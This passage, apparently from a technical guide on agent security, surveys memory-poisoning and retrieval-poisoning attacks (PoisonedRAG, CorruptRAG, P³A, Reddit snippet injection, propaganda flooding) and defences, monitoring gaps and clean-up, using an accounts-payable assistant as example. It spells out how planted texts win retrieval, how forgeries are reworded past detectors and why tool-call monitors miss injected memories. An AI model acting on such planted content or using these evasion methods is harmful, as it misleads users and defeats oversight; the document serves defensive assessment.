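- implausibly perfect results;
- a standard opening.

Each sign counts for a fifth of the score, and the guard rejects an entry that scores above 0.5. SENTINEL cut FARMA's success rate to 0% for the health-records and shopping agents and to 6% for the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 honest records.

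These results hold only if the attacker doesn't know the signs. Karamchandani and colleagues admit that SENTINEL gave no significant protection against reworded entries. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, then gave a language model the list of signs and asked it to write notes that avoided them. Some notes in the first batch got through on every model they tested. In their main comparison, reworded forgeries succeeded against SENTINEL in 99% to 100% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, about the same as with no defence.

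Rahman and Kim also found that SENTINEL blocked 33% of legitimate work, which seems to contradict the clean result on 326 records. The results differ because the researchers wrote their honest test records in three styles, and SENTINEL rejected the one that resembled a formal audit log. The 33% therefore reflects their choice of styles and isn't a rate to expect in practice. But a company whose agents keep formal logs could lose many of them.

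Their own defence checks the agent's memory against a separate log of the safety steps that actually ran, regardless of how the memory is worded. Trusted software keeps the log, and the agent can't write to it directly. When the agent tries to skip a step that its memory records as done, the software looks for a matching event in the log and runs the step if it finds none. No forged record succeeded in 300 reworded attempts on each of three models, and the software never blocked a skip that the log supported. Signatures failed almost completely in the same tests, because the attacker was using a component with permission to write.

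For the accounts-payable assistant, the log would record each phone call to a supplier. A planted note saying that someone had confirmed the new account would have no effect unless the log also showed the call. Each entry has to include the account number as well as the supplier, or last year's call about an old account could authorise a payment to a new one. Rahman and Kim tested a simpler version that ignored whom a step concerned, and it accepted a genuine check on one subject as a check on another. The defence also covers only the decisions that someone has connected to the log, so a false memory can still cause a different harmful action.

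### Approval before consequential actions

Requiring a person's approval can stop a wrong payment no matter how the false memory got in. It doesn't prevent wrong answers, slanted recommendations or wrongful refusals, because these never produce an action to approve. Its main drawback is the number of requests, since people who approve hundreds of harmless actions stop reading the requests.

The choice of detection rule strongly affects the number of false alarms. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a rule that flags any email to an unapproved outside address. It flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails. When the rule also required the agent to have read its memory first, it still flagged 45% of them.

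The payments assistant could have a much narrower rule that requires a phone call only when the account number is new and its source is unconfirmed. This rule depends on an accurate provenance record, so the controls on saving to memory still matter even when a person makes the final decision.

### Why a monitor may see nothing

Many monitoring tools read only the log of an agent's tool calls, so whether they can detect a memory attack depends on how the agent gets its memories. Some agents call a search tool, which the log records. In others, such as HERMES, one of the two agents in MPBench, the surrounding software picks the memories and adds them to the context window before the model starts. The log then has no record of the retrieval and shows only an ordinary request followed by an ordinary action.

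Leong tested both designs, one where the agent reads memory through a logged tool and one where the software supplies it. Where agents could get the attacker's address only through the logged tool, all 289 successful attacks showed a memory read before the agent sent anything out. That result was almost guaranteed, since the agent had no other way to learn the address. In a version of MINJA on GPT-4.1, the same pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks when the agent used a logged tool and in none of 141 when the software supplied the memory.

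Even where the pattern is visible, it makes a poor alarm because harmless sessions often show it too. An agent that looks up a colleague's address and then sends an email also reads its memory first. Across 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions showed the pattern. If 10 of 1,000 sessions were attacks, the monitor would raise about 245 false alarms and at most 10 real ones, even at the lowest of these rates.

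An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended the pattern as a first filter before a check on the recipient. The later version withdraws that advice because the recipient check flagged every legitimate external email and the two together still flagged nearly half. An assessor who finds the earlier recommendation in a vendor's document should treat it as out of date.

Operators can log the retrievals that the software performs as separate events, which common telemetry standards already allow. If the log also names each entry and its source, a monitor can check whether an unconfirmed email supplied the account number in a payment, which is much more useful than checking only whether the agent read its memory.

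### Why deleting one entry isn't enough

By the time someone notices a poisoned memory entry, the agent may have written others from it. In *MemoryDojo*, the agent fetched the poisoned text and acted on it, and the memory system then saved a record of that session. The researchers removed the fetched memories from the record before saving it, so the poison spread through what the agent had said and done. With the tuned attack texts, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that fetched any poison got some of it from these newer entries, depending on the memory system. Deleting the original entries late in a run would have left the newer ones in place.

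Poisoned content can remain in many places after an attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, shared stores and audit records. Skills may be the worst place for it, since an agent can run a saved procedure without consulting the record it came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an experiment, SkillJack, in which 80.0% of attacks that worked through a skill survived the deletion of the original poisoned records.

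*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) measured the same problem with invented secrets. Researchers gave an agent a secret, deleted the record and then asked for it. Qwen2.5 7B used what remained to recover the secret in about two thirds of cases, while matching agents that had never seen it recovered none. In one version, only separately stored parts of the secret and a public rule for combining them survived, but three small models still rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases. A search for the exact text of a forged account number could miss such remnants.

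Asking the agent to forget is even less reliable. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), most memory systems did not change their stored memories after such a request. A simple retrieval system had no way to delete anything and saved the request as another entry. Mem0, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, forgot none of the single facts that users asked it to forget.

### The clean-up procedure

1. Stop the agent from saving anything, end its running sessions and keep a copy of the memory as evidence.
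2. Find the first bad entry and the text it came from.
3. Trace everything the agent derived from that entry.
4. Restore an earlier copy of the memory, or delete and rebuild the affected entries.
5. Retest before letting the agent save again.

Running sessions have to end because they hold their own copies of information from memory. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting a stored record in the middle of a task changed nothing, because the information was still in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. If restarting would take too much computation, the software can rerun only the steps that depended on the record. In that study, this took about a ninth of the computation of a full reset, but the software needs a log of which steps those were.

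To find the bad entry, *MemAudit* (2026) combines an estimate of how much the harmful behaviour depends on each stored memory with a search for entries that fit poorly with the rest. The entry it ranks highest may be a copy of an earlier one, so the investigator should trace its provenance back to the earliest entry. Searching for suspicious wording works badly. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven recovery procedures, and a set of content detectors scored 0.036 on its measure of recovery, close to the result of doing nothing. The best procedure, which removed entries that came from untrusted sources, scored 0.64.

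For the tracing step, *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes first withdrawing every entry derived from the bad one, then restoring entries only after checking them. Otherwise, the agent could fetch a bad summary while someone is still examining it. The method needs a record of which entries came from which, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that systems that condense memories into summaries may already have destroyed that record. In that case, the safe course is to treat everything saved since the first bad entry as suspect.

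Restoring a copy from before the attack is the most certain repair, but it loses every legitimate entry made since then. If the forged notice arrived three weeks ago, the assistant loses three weeks of real changes and may pay into an account that an honest supplier has since closed. The company can recover some of these changes by processing the legitimate emails again, if it removes the forged one first. Otherwise the assistant will read it and save the same note again.

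Selective deletion keeps more of the memory, but agents do it badly. Chen and colleagues poisoned the memories of agents in 24 configurations, then gave each agent a general repair request that didn't identify the bad entry. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but kept all the legitimate memories they should have kept in only 62.5%. They achieved both, a full repair, in 56.1%. Results varied widely with the surrounding software. With the A-MEM memory system and GPT-5.5, full repair succeeded in 93% of cases on OpenClaw and 24% on HERMES. Each case ran only once, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

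Entries that mix good and bad material are the hardest to repair. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) counts the sources behind each summary, deletes a summary that rests only on the removed source, and keeps one that has other support. This works for deleting private data, but after a poisoning, a summary that is kept may still contain the false claim, so the software should rewrite it from the remaining sources. In *memorywire*'s tests, no automatic procedure could remove a hostile instruction from an otherwise genuine, trusted memory without destroying the genuine part, so its recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to handle. *Forgetting Is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes weakening suspicious memories gradually instead of deleting them. That may suit remembered preferences but is a poor choice for bank details, because retrieving a poisoned entry even once more can send money to a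 thief.

The retest can follow the usual procedure for testing memory across sessions, comparing the agent with a copy that never read the forged notice. The assessor should also ask the agent for legitimate details saved before and after the attack, to see what the repair destroyed, and send a new forged notice to check whether the original route is still open. Meanwhile, someone has to review every payment drafted since the first bad entry, because cleaning the memory doesn't recover money already sent.

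## How a retrieval corpus gets tainted

Retrieval poisoning means placing documents in a collection that an agent searches, so that the agent finds them for questions the attacker has chosen and they change its answer. An example is the contractor's page that waives the phone call, planted in the accounts-payable assistant's policy library. Unlike memory poisoning, this attack doesn't require getting the agent to save anything, because people other than the agent fill the collection, and every later search can return what they add.

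### How dense retrieval works

The best-known attacks target dense retrieval, which compares texts by meaning and not by shared words. It has four steps.

1. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into passages. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each passage into an embedding, the list of numbers that AgentPoison also exploits.
2. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a list of the same length.
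3. The software scores every passage by how similar its list is to the question's. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results.
4. The software gives the model the question and the k passages with the highest scores. Many studies set k to 5.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a clerk asks whether a changed bank account needs a phone call, and the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The genuine page on bank changes is at (0.8, 0.6) and scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A page on travel expenses at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a page or whether it is true, so a planted page that opens by repeating the clerk's question might have an embedding almost exactly at (0.6, 0.8) and score about 1.0, ahead of the genuine page.

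### The attacker's two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, wrote the attack down as an optimisation problem. Let D be the collection and Γ the planted texts, and let E(Q; D ∪ Γ) be the k passages that the search returns for question Q. The attacker picks M questions and a false answer Rᵢ for each, then tries to maximise

(1/M) × the number of questions Qᵢ for which LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ

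The planted texts enter this formula only through E. If none of them is among the k passages, the model receives the same input as it would without the attack, so the attack can't change the answer. A planted text must therefore rank in the top k, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition. It must then lead the model to the false answer, which they call the generation condition. They check the generation condition by giving a model the planted text alone, reasoning that a text that produces the false answer by itself is more likely to do so alongside others.

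A planted text must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the false answer, and it can easily do one without the other. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions answered from Wikipedia, planted copies of the question took all five places in the retrieved results but produced the false answer only 3% of the time, because they contained no answer. False passages without the question took about half the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time.

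### How PoisonedRAG meets both

PoisonedRAG builds each planted text by joining two parts, P = S + I. S is meant to get the text retrieved, and I is meant to change the answer.

The attacker has a language model write I, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. If a model that sees only this passage doesn't give the false answer, the attacker has the passage rewritten. Getting a passage that worked took between one and three attempts on average.

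The method for S depends on the attacker's access. In the black-box version, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, and simply uses the question as S, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic if the company uses a publicly available one. The attacker starts from the question and changes it step by step to raise the score:

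S = the S′ that maximises Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ + I))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim is the similarity score.

In each collection, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions. The table shows how often the false answer appeared in the responses of three of the eight models they tested.

| Collection | Genuine passages | Black-box: PaLM 2 / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | White-box: PaLM 2 / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
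| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% / 92% / 97% | 97% / 99% / 99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% / 98% / 93% | 94% / 99% / 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% / 89% / 92% | 90% / 93% / 91% |

Access to the retriever made little difference, so keeping its details secret would not have protected these systems. The scoring slightly overstates the attack's success, because it also counts responses that mention the false answer only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues read the responses themselves, the black-box attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

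All these models are now several generations old, and the set-up searched only once before answering. The attack succeeded less often against an agent that ran its own searches, working on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three collections. Zou and colleagues don't explain the drop. One likely reason is that the agent words its searches differently from the user, so a text that repeats the user's question is a poorer match.

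### Why five documents are enough

Five poisoned documents make up 0.005% of a collection of 100,000, but they can fill every place in the search results for one question if the retriever returns five documents per question (k = 5). On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's black-box texts took 96% of the places. Zou and colleagues also tested the attack on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, where five texts are about 0.00002% of the total, and the black-box version succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

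A large collection offers little protection because planted texts compete only with the passages closest to the question. Adding a million pages about football won't lower the rank of a false page about bank accounts when someone asks about bank accounts. An assessor should therefore measure the share of retrieved passages that an attack controls, rather than the share of the collection it poisons.

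This also limits what PoisonedRAG shows about the models. They were given five passages, nearly all of which supported the false answer, and a model in a RAG system is supposed to answer from the passages it is given. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more passages than they had planted, so that some were genuine, the attack succeeded less often.

### One document instead of five

Later attacks plant fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CorruptRAG, which plants only one per question. If the system retrieves that text along with four others, those four are genuine, and some probably give the right answer. To counter them, the planted text mentions the right answer and calls it outdated. In a second version, a language model rewrites this claim as ordinary prose so that it can also affect related questions.

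CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time on four GPT models and the same three collections, compared with 52% to 83% for a single black-box PoisonedRAG text. Retrieving 30 passages instead of 5 made little difference. The attacker must know the correct answer, which is rarely secret, but needs no access to the system's models or existing documents.

The contractor's waiver works much the same way. The assistant can retrieve it along with the real rule, treat both as valid, and tell the clerk that no call is needed.

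Two more single-document attacks make the false claim look better supported. AuthChain backs the false answer with an invented chain of evidence and an authority. A later attack, introduced in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a document saying that the accepted answer was right until invented events overturned it, and listing institutions that now endorse the new one. In that paper's tests on Natural Questions, with four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, ToxicRAG succeeded 86% to 91% of the time and AuthChain 80% to 83%. A judge model counted an attack as successful when the answer adopted the false claim and the answer before the attack had not.

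The collections in this test were unrealistic. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted texts, one for each question, so nearly half the collection was planted. On MS-MARCO, where they indexed 9,139 genuine passages, ToxicRAG succeeded 61% to 63% of the time, but the questions were also different, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of collection size.

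ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain is also uncertain. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time in the main comparison but 71% in a later test with the same listed settings. That 17-point gap is much larger than its 5-point lead over AuthChain on that model. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. On Natural Questions, CorruptRAG's simpler version succeeded 89% to 97% of the time in the paper that introduced it, but 47% to 58% in Lu and colleagues' tests. The ranking of these attacks is therefore unsettled, but in all of these tests a single document was often enough.

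### False facts and hidden instructions

Torres and colleagues found that filters for injected instructions mostly miss false facts aimed at an agent's memory. Such filters also mostly miss false facts in planted documents. Zhang and colleagues tested planted instructions and planted false facts on Natural Questions, using a language model to check passages for injected instructions. It caught 95% of the instruction texts and cut that attack's success rate to 6%. It caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's false-fact texts, and that attack still succeeded 92% to 94% of the time. In the CorruptRAG runs, the detector also flagged 20% of the genuine passages, twice the rate for planted ones.

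Warning the answering model about instructions in the passages didn't help against false facts either. The warning lowered the instruction attack's success rate from 78% to 63% but left CorruptRAG's almost unchanged.

A policy library is harder to filter because its genuine documents are full of instructions. A filter strict enough to remove "no phone call is necessary for small invoices" would probably remove the company's real rules too.

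### Slanting a whole topic

PoisonedRAG and the single-document attacks assume that the attacker knows the question. An attacker who wants to change what an agent says about a drug or a politician doesn't know the exact question, because users will ask about the topic in many ways. But questions on one topic tend to have similar embeddings, so a text whose embedding is near the middle of the group can rank high for many of them.

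*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several attacks of this kind. GASLITE makes planted texts rank high for unseen questions on a subject. It uses the embedding model's gradients, which show how each change to a text affects its embedding. UniC-RAG groups many different questions and writes a small set of texts to cover them. FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG try to change the stance of the answers. FlippedRAG is a black-box attack, so it doesn't need the retriever's parameters.

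Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 describe attacks that target unknown future questions or try to extract as much of a collection as possible. Only 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of 15 evaluation papers address such attacks. An assessor worried about slanted advice will therefore find few ready-made tests, and a defence that did well against PoisonedRAG has probably never been tested against an attack that slants advice.

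### Getting past a reranker

Many working systems have a second stage, called a reranker. The retriever fetches perhaps 100 candidates, and the reranker processes the question together with each one and picks the best five. This lets the reranker detect that a question pasted at the front of a passage fits badly with the rest, which the retriever can't do because it encodes questions and passages separately.

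In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers on 1,000 ordinary questions per collection, with no examples of attacks. They also added the user's question to every candidate text, so that attackers gained nothing by pasting it into their own. The table gives results on Natural Questions for Llama 3 8B, with five planted texts per question. An attack succeeds if the false answer appears in the first sentence of the response.

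| Attack | Without a reranker | With the MiniLM reranker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, simple version | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| P²A (Yang and colleagues) | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| P³A (Yang and colleagues) | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The older attacks are much less effective against systems with a reranker, so their published success rates probably overstate the danger to those systems. P²A regains much of that effectiveness just by changing how the passage is written. A language model writes a confident, encyclopedia-like passage that gives the false answer at once and stays on the subject, and rerankers tend to score such passages highly. P³A then alters about 1% of the characters, choosing the edits that raise the reranker's score most.

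P³A requires the reranker's parameters, but an attacker may be able to tune the planted texts on a different reranker. On HotpotQA, texts tuned on one reranker succeeded 66% to 71% of the time against another. On MS-MARCO, switching rerankers in one direction cut the success rate from 53.0% to 39.4%. With only one planted text per question, P³A succeeded on 58.6% of questions in Natural Questions and 31.6% in MS-MARCO. The attacked system was already weak, since Llama 3 8B with the reranker answered only 37% of Natural Questions correctly without an attack.

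These are the access requirements of the attacks on known questions:

| Attack | Planted texts per question | What the attacker must know about the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Five | Nothing |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Five | The retriever's parameters |
| CorruptRAG | One | Nothing, but must know the correct answer |
| AuthChain and ToxicRAG, as Lu and colleagues ran them | One | Nothing |
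| P²A | Five, or fewer with less success | Nothing |
| P³A | Five, or fewer with less success | The parameters of the reranker or a similar one |

All of these attacks also require a way to add documents to the collection. For the policy library, that limits the attackers to people with upload rights and anyone who can get them to accept a tainted document.

### The web as a collection anyone can write to

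Anyone can publish a page that a web-searching agent might retrieve. But an attacker's new page has to compete for a place in the search results, so an easier method is to add text to a page that already ranks well.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on deep-research agents, which break a question into many searches and write a report with citations. The attacker can't predict those searches, but may not need to. The measure that matters is how often a page u comes up across a topic:

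ρ(u) = questions on the topic for which the agent retrieves u / all questions on the topic

One study ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and YouTube, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. The agents also retrieved some pages repeatedly. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

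For each agent and topic, the attack used the user-written page that the agent retrieved most often. The researchers used software to intercept the search results rather than posting anything online. The software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to that page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows.

| Agent | Altered page retrieved | Report names the invented product | Report names it, when the page was retrieved |
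| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the attacker's text, but the results show that this range covers only the runs where the agent retrieved the page. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invented product.

Even those figures depend on the attacker being well informed and lucky. The researchers chose the pages from the agents' search records, whereas an outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches. They also put the words directly into the snippet, but a real commenter can't control which words a search engine shows, and a moderator may delete the comment first. When the agents read whole Reddit threads instead, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three pages, 18% to 31% of reports named the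 product. The end of the thread is the worst position for the attacker, so a popular comment near the top might do better.

The attack's success also depended on what the page promoted. When the agents retrieved the altered page, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance service 45% to 100% of the time but an invented cryptocurrency only 0% to 30% of the time. The researchers suspect that the models are more cautious about unfamiliar cryptocurrencies.

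After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of Reddit communities on medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there. The researchers then simulated the attack by putting 460 supplement questions to Co-STORM, which recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. Nobody has measured how often the real attempts worked.

Press coverage in June 2026 went further than the evidence. Antipov (2026), *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?"), names ChatGPT in its headline, but the researchers never attacked it, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. They counted the sources that two commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions. User-written pages made up 3 of the 748 citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 623 of the 5,157 from Google's Gemini Deep Research.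 Gemini therefore looks more exposed, though frequently citing such pages doesn't prove that a planted comment would fool it. Reddit told reporters that it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to confirm that a person is behind them.

Some businesses already pay for this kind of influence. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network in China in which clients pay a vendor, the vendor publishes articles through its accounts on content platforms, and AI assistants retrieve and cite the articles. For one campaign, 51 of the 98 references behind answers from Wenxin, a Chinese assistant, had titles that matched the campaign's message. Each article can be harmless by itself, but an assistant that cites ten of them may appear to have checked ten independent sources.

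### State propaganda

Governments can flood the web on a much larger scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that Pravda, a Moscow-based network, had published more than 3.6 million articles in a year. According to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, the network aims to influence chatbots more than human readers.

Some of this material reaches chatbots' answers. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Euronews, July 2026) reported researchers' findings that chatbots were citing an outlet under EU sanctions. NewsGuard reports that when DeepSeek was asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, it repeated the false claim that more than a third of the population had, citing the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot answered the same question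 using a site from a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

The following month, NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots and search engines on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, with more reassuring results (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots but still disputed the claims more often than not.

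Another NewsGuard audit from August, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 24% of the time, and seven Chinese ones 53% of the time. The difference came mainly from the Chinese chatbots declining to answer, so the 53% isn't the rate at which they repeated the claims.

The July and August reports can both be right, because they measured different things. A citation shows that propaganda met the retrieval condition. A chatbot can cite Sputnik and still tell the user that Sputnik's claim is false, so the attack fails the generation condition. Widely spread falsehoods also tend to attract news reports and fact-checks, which the same search can find. There are no fact-checks of an invented supplement or of a false notice that one small supplier has changed its bank, so good results on famous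 propaganda are weak evidence that an agent would catch either.

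## Testing a retrieval system and its defences

Most published success rates for retrieval poisoning come from tests that use trivia questions and public document collections. To find out how its own agent would behave, a company has to plant poisoned documents in a copy of the collection the agent searches.

### The procedure

1. Copy the real collection and its search settings to a test system.
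2. Choose questions whose wrong answers would cause harm, and a second set that the attack doesn't target.
3. Record the answers to both sets from the clean copy, then again with the search switched off.
4. Add one planted document for each harmful question, and later several.
5. Measure how often the search returns a planted document, how often the answer changes to the attacker's, and how far accuracy falls on the untouched questions.
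6. Turn on the defence and repeat steps 3 to 5.
7. Rewrite the planted documents to get past that defence, and test again.

For the accounts-payable assistant, the harmful questions would include the various ways a clerk might ask whether a changed bank account needs a phone call. The untouched questions could cover travel expenses or invoice deadlines. As with memory tests, a clean result means little unless the search can find the planted page.

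The test copy has to be realistic because planted documents compete with genuine ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the same attacks on standard collections and on versions with extra texts that gave the right answer. On Natural Questions, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer 62% of the time in the original collection, 11% with a medium number of extra texts and 3% with a large number. CorruptRAG's rewritten version succeeded more often, at 88%, 50% and 20%. In the original collection, usually only one of the five texts the search returned contained the right answer. A policy library is probably similar, since a company normally states each rule once, so a test on a collection that repeats every fact many times would understate the risk.

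Switching the search off shows which questions the model can answer from its training. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 90% of the Natural Questions sample correctly with no documents and 82% with them. On questions like these, a defence can score well by ignoring the collection and relying on what the model learned in training. That won't work for a company's rule about phone calls, which no model learned in training. The assessor should judge a defence mainly on questions that the model gets wrong with the search off.

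The assessor should also count right answers and the attacker's answers separately, because some answers are neither. With one defence in the benchmark, the system gave PoisonedRAG's false answer 31% of the time and the right answer 43% of the time. The remaining 26% were refusals or other errors, which could delay an honest supplier's payment.

### What each defence assumes

Controlling who can add documents keeps a planted page out of the collection, provided the company knows every route in and the people with access are honest and careful. It doesn't protect an agent that searches the open web. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists access control among the defences for these systems, but the comparative benchmark doesn't test it, because its attackers can already change the sources. A company can test it by trying to upload a page as each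 type of user. If a second person had to approve every change to a payment rule, the contractor's waiver would get in only if that person missed it.

TrustRAG filters the documents that a search returns. As Wei and colleagues describe it, TrustRAG groups these documents by their embeddings and treats a group of very similar ones as suspicious. It also compares their wording to avoid discarding genuine documents with the planted ones, then checks what remains against the model's own knowledge. This grouping relies on planted documents resembling each other more than genuine ones do. A single planted document has no other planted documents to be grouped with, so the system has to rely on the model's knowledge to catch it.

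Two other defences change how the search scores a document. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, observe that a piece of a genuine document usually has an embedding similar to that of the whole. RAGPart cuts each document into pieces, averages the embeddings of different combinations, and runs a separate search for each combination. With three pieces taken two at a time, there are three searches, and each piece is in two of the combinations. If an attacker has added search-friendly words to one piece, averaging dilutes their effect in both. RAGPart then keeps the documents that appear in the most result lists.

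RAGMask takes a longer list of results and hides a few words of each document at a time. If hiding some words lowers a document's similarity to the question by more than a set amount, RAGMask removes those words and ranks the documents again.

Both methods assume that a planted document ranks high because of a small part of its text. The tests fit that assumption because the researchers added text to randomly chosen, irrelevant documents to make the search return them. The contractor's waiver is entirely about changed bank details, so it would probably still rank high after dilution or masking.

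A layered sieve combines several checks. TRIS, from Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, has three:

- **Grouping:** it encodes the retrieved passages with a second embedding model and keeps the largest group.
- **Wording:** it drops passages whose opening words nearly repeat the question.
- **Consistency:** it asks a language model for its own answer, then drops passages that clearly contradict that answer without evidence of a legitimate update.

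The idea is that an attacker will struggle to pass all three checks at once. But the consistency check keeps any passage it can't judge. In a small test with ten questions about events after the model's training, it kept every passage, so it did no harm but gave no protection. The other two checks removed all 30 planted passages. The consistency check would probably also keep everything from a private policy library.

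ShieldRAG searches twice. After the first search, it drops documents that share too few or suspiciously many words with the question, and gets a candidate answer from each remaining document. It then searches for evidence on each candidate, excluding the documents that produced the candidates. Finally, the model weighs the new evidence together with its own knowledge. The method assumes the collection contains genuine evidence beyond the first batch of documents. In a library with one page per rule, the second search could exclude the only page with the right answer.

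### The arithmetic of voting

RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can't affect how the model reads the others. It combines keywords or word probabilities, but a simple vote is enough to show the principle.

Suppose the search returns five passages, and every clean passage gives the right answer. If two are poisoned, the right answer wins by 3 votes to 2, but if three are poisoned, the false answer wins by the same margin. With an odd number of passages k, the right answer wins as long as no more than (k − 1)/2 are poisoned.

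A certificate of robustness turns this count into a guarantee that, for this question and these passages, nothing an attacker writes in up to two of the five places can change the winning answer. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

The certificate doesn't limit how many of the retrieved passages an attacker can supply. PoisonedRAG's five texts often fill all five places, leaving no clean passages in the vote. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is true, so if the genuine pages are out of date, it protects the outdated answer.

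Pathmanathan and colleagues object that voting also requires the search to find plenty of genuine documents, each sufficient by itself to answer the question. Suppose only one of the five passages contains the rule and the other four don't address it. Replacing one irrelevant passage with a poisoned one ties the vote at 1 to 1, and replacing two lets the attacker win. Even without an attack, voting reduces accuracy on questions that require facts from several documents. On HotpotQA, which consists of such questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in Wei and colleagues' tests was 81% with ordinary retrieval and 43% with RobustRAG.

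The number of retrieved passages also has a large effect. Bin Munir and colleagues planted five texts per question and retrieved 50 passages, so at most a tenth of the passages were poisoned, and PoisonedRAG succeeded against RobustRAG in 1% to 5% of cases. Wei and colleagues planted the same number but retrieved only five passages, and PoisonedRAG succeeded in 71% to 95% of cases. A success rate reported for a voting defence is therefore of little use without the number of passages retrieved.

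### The comparative benchmark

A benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, published in May 2025, covers 13 attacks and seven defences. Its default setup uses GPT-4o-mini and retrieves five texts. The table gives results on Natural Questions for two attacks that plant false answers and one jamming attack, which tries to make the system refuse to answer. The first figure is how often the attacker got the intended response, and the second is how often the system answered correctly.

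| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG, rewritten | Jamming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% / 27% | 88% / 4% | 87% / 13% |
| Rewording the question | 62% / 25% | 83% / 4% | 97% / 2% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 60% / 27% | 89% / 4% | 88% / 12% |
| Filter for unusual embeddings | 61% / 27% | 89% / 4% | 87% / 12% |
| InstructRAG | 57% / 39% | 62% / 37% | 0% / 78% |
| Astute RAG | 58% / 39% | 69% / 23% | 1% / 73% |
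| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 26% / 46% | 11% / 78% |
| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 4% / 70% | 1% / 74% |

The two simple filters and rewording the question barely helped. Fluent false text gets past the filters, and a reworded question still has nearly the same meaning, so the search finds the same planted documents. InstructRAG has the model explain which documents are useful, and Astute RAG has it compare them with its own knowledge. Both nearly eliminated jamming but let most of the false answers through, so testing them only with jamming attacks would have made them look much more effective than they were.

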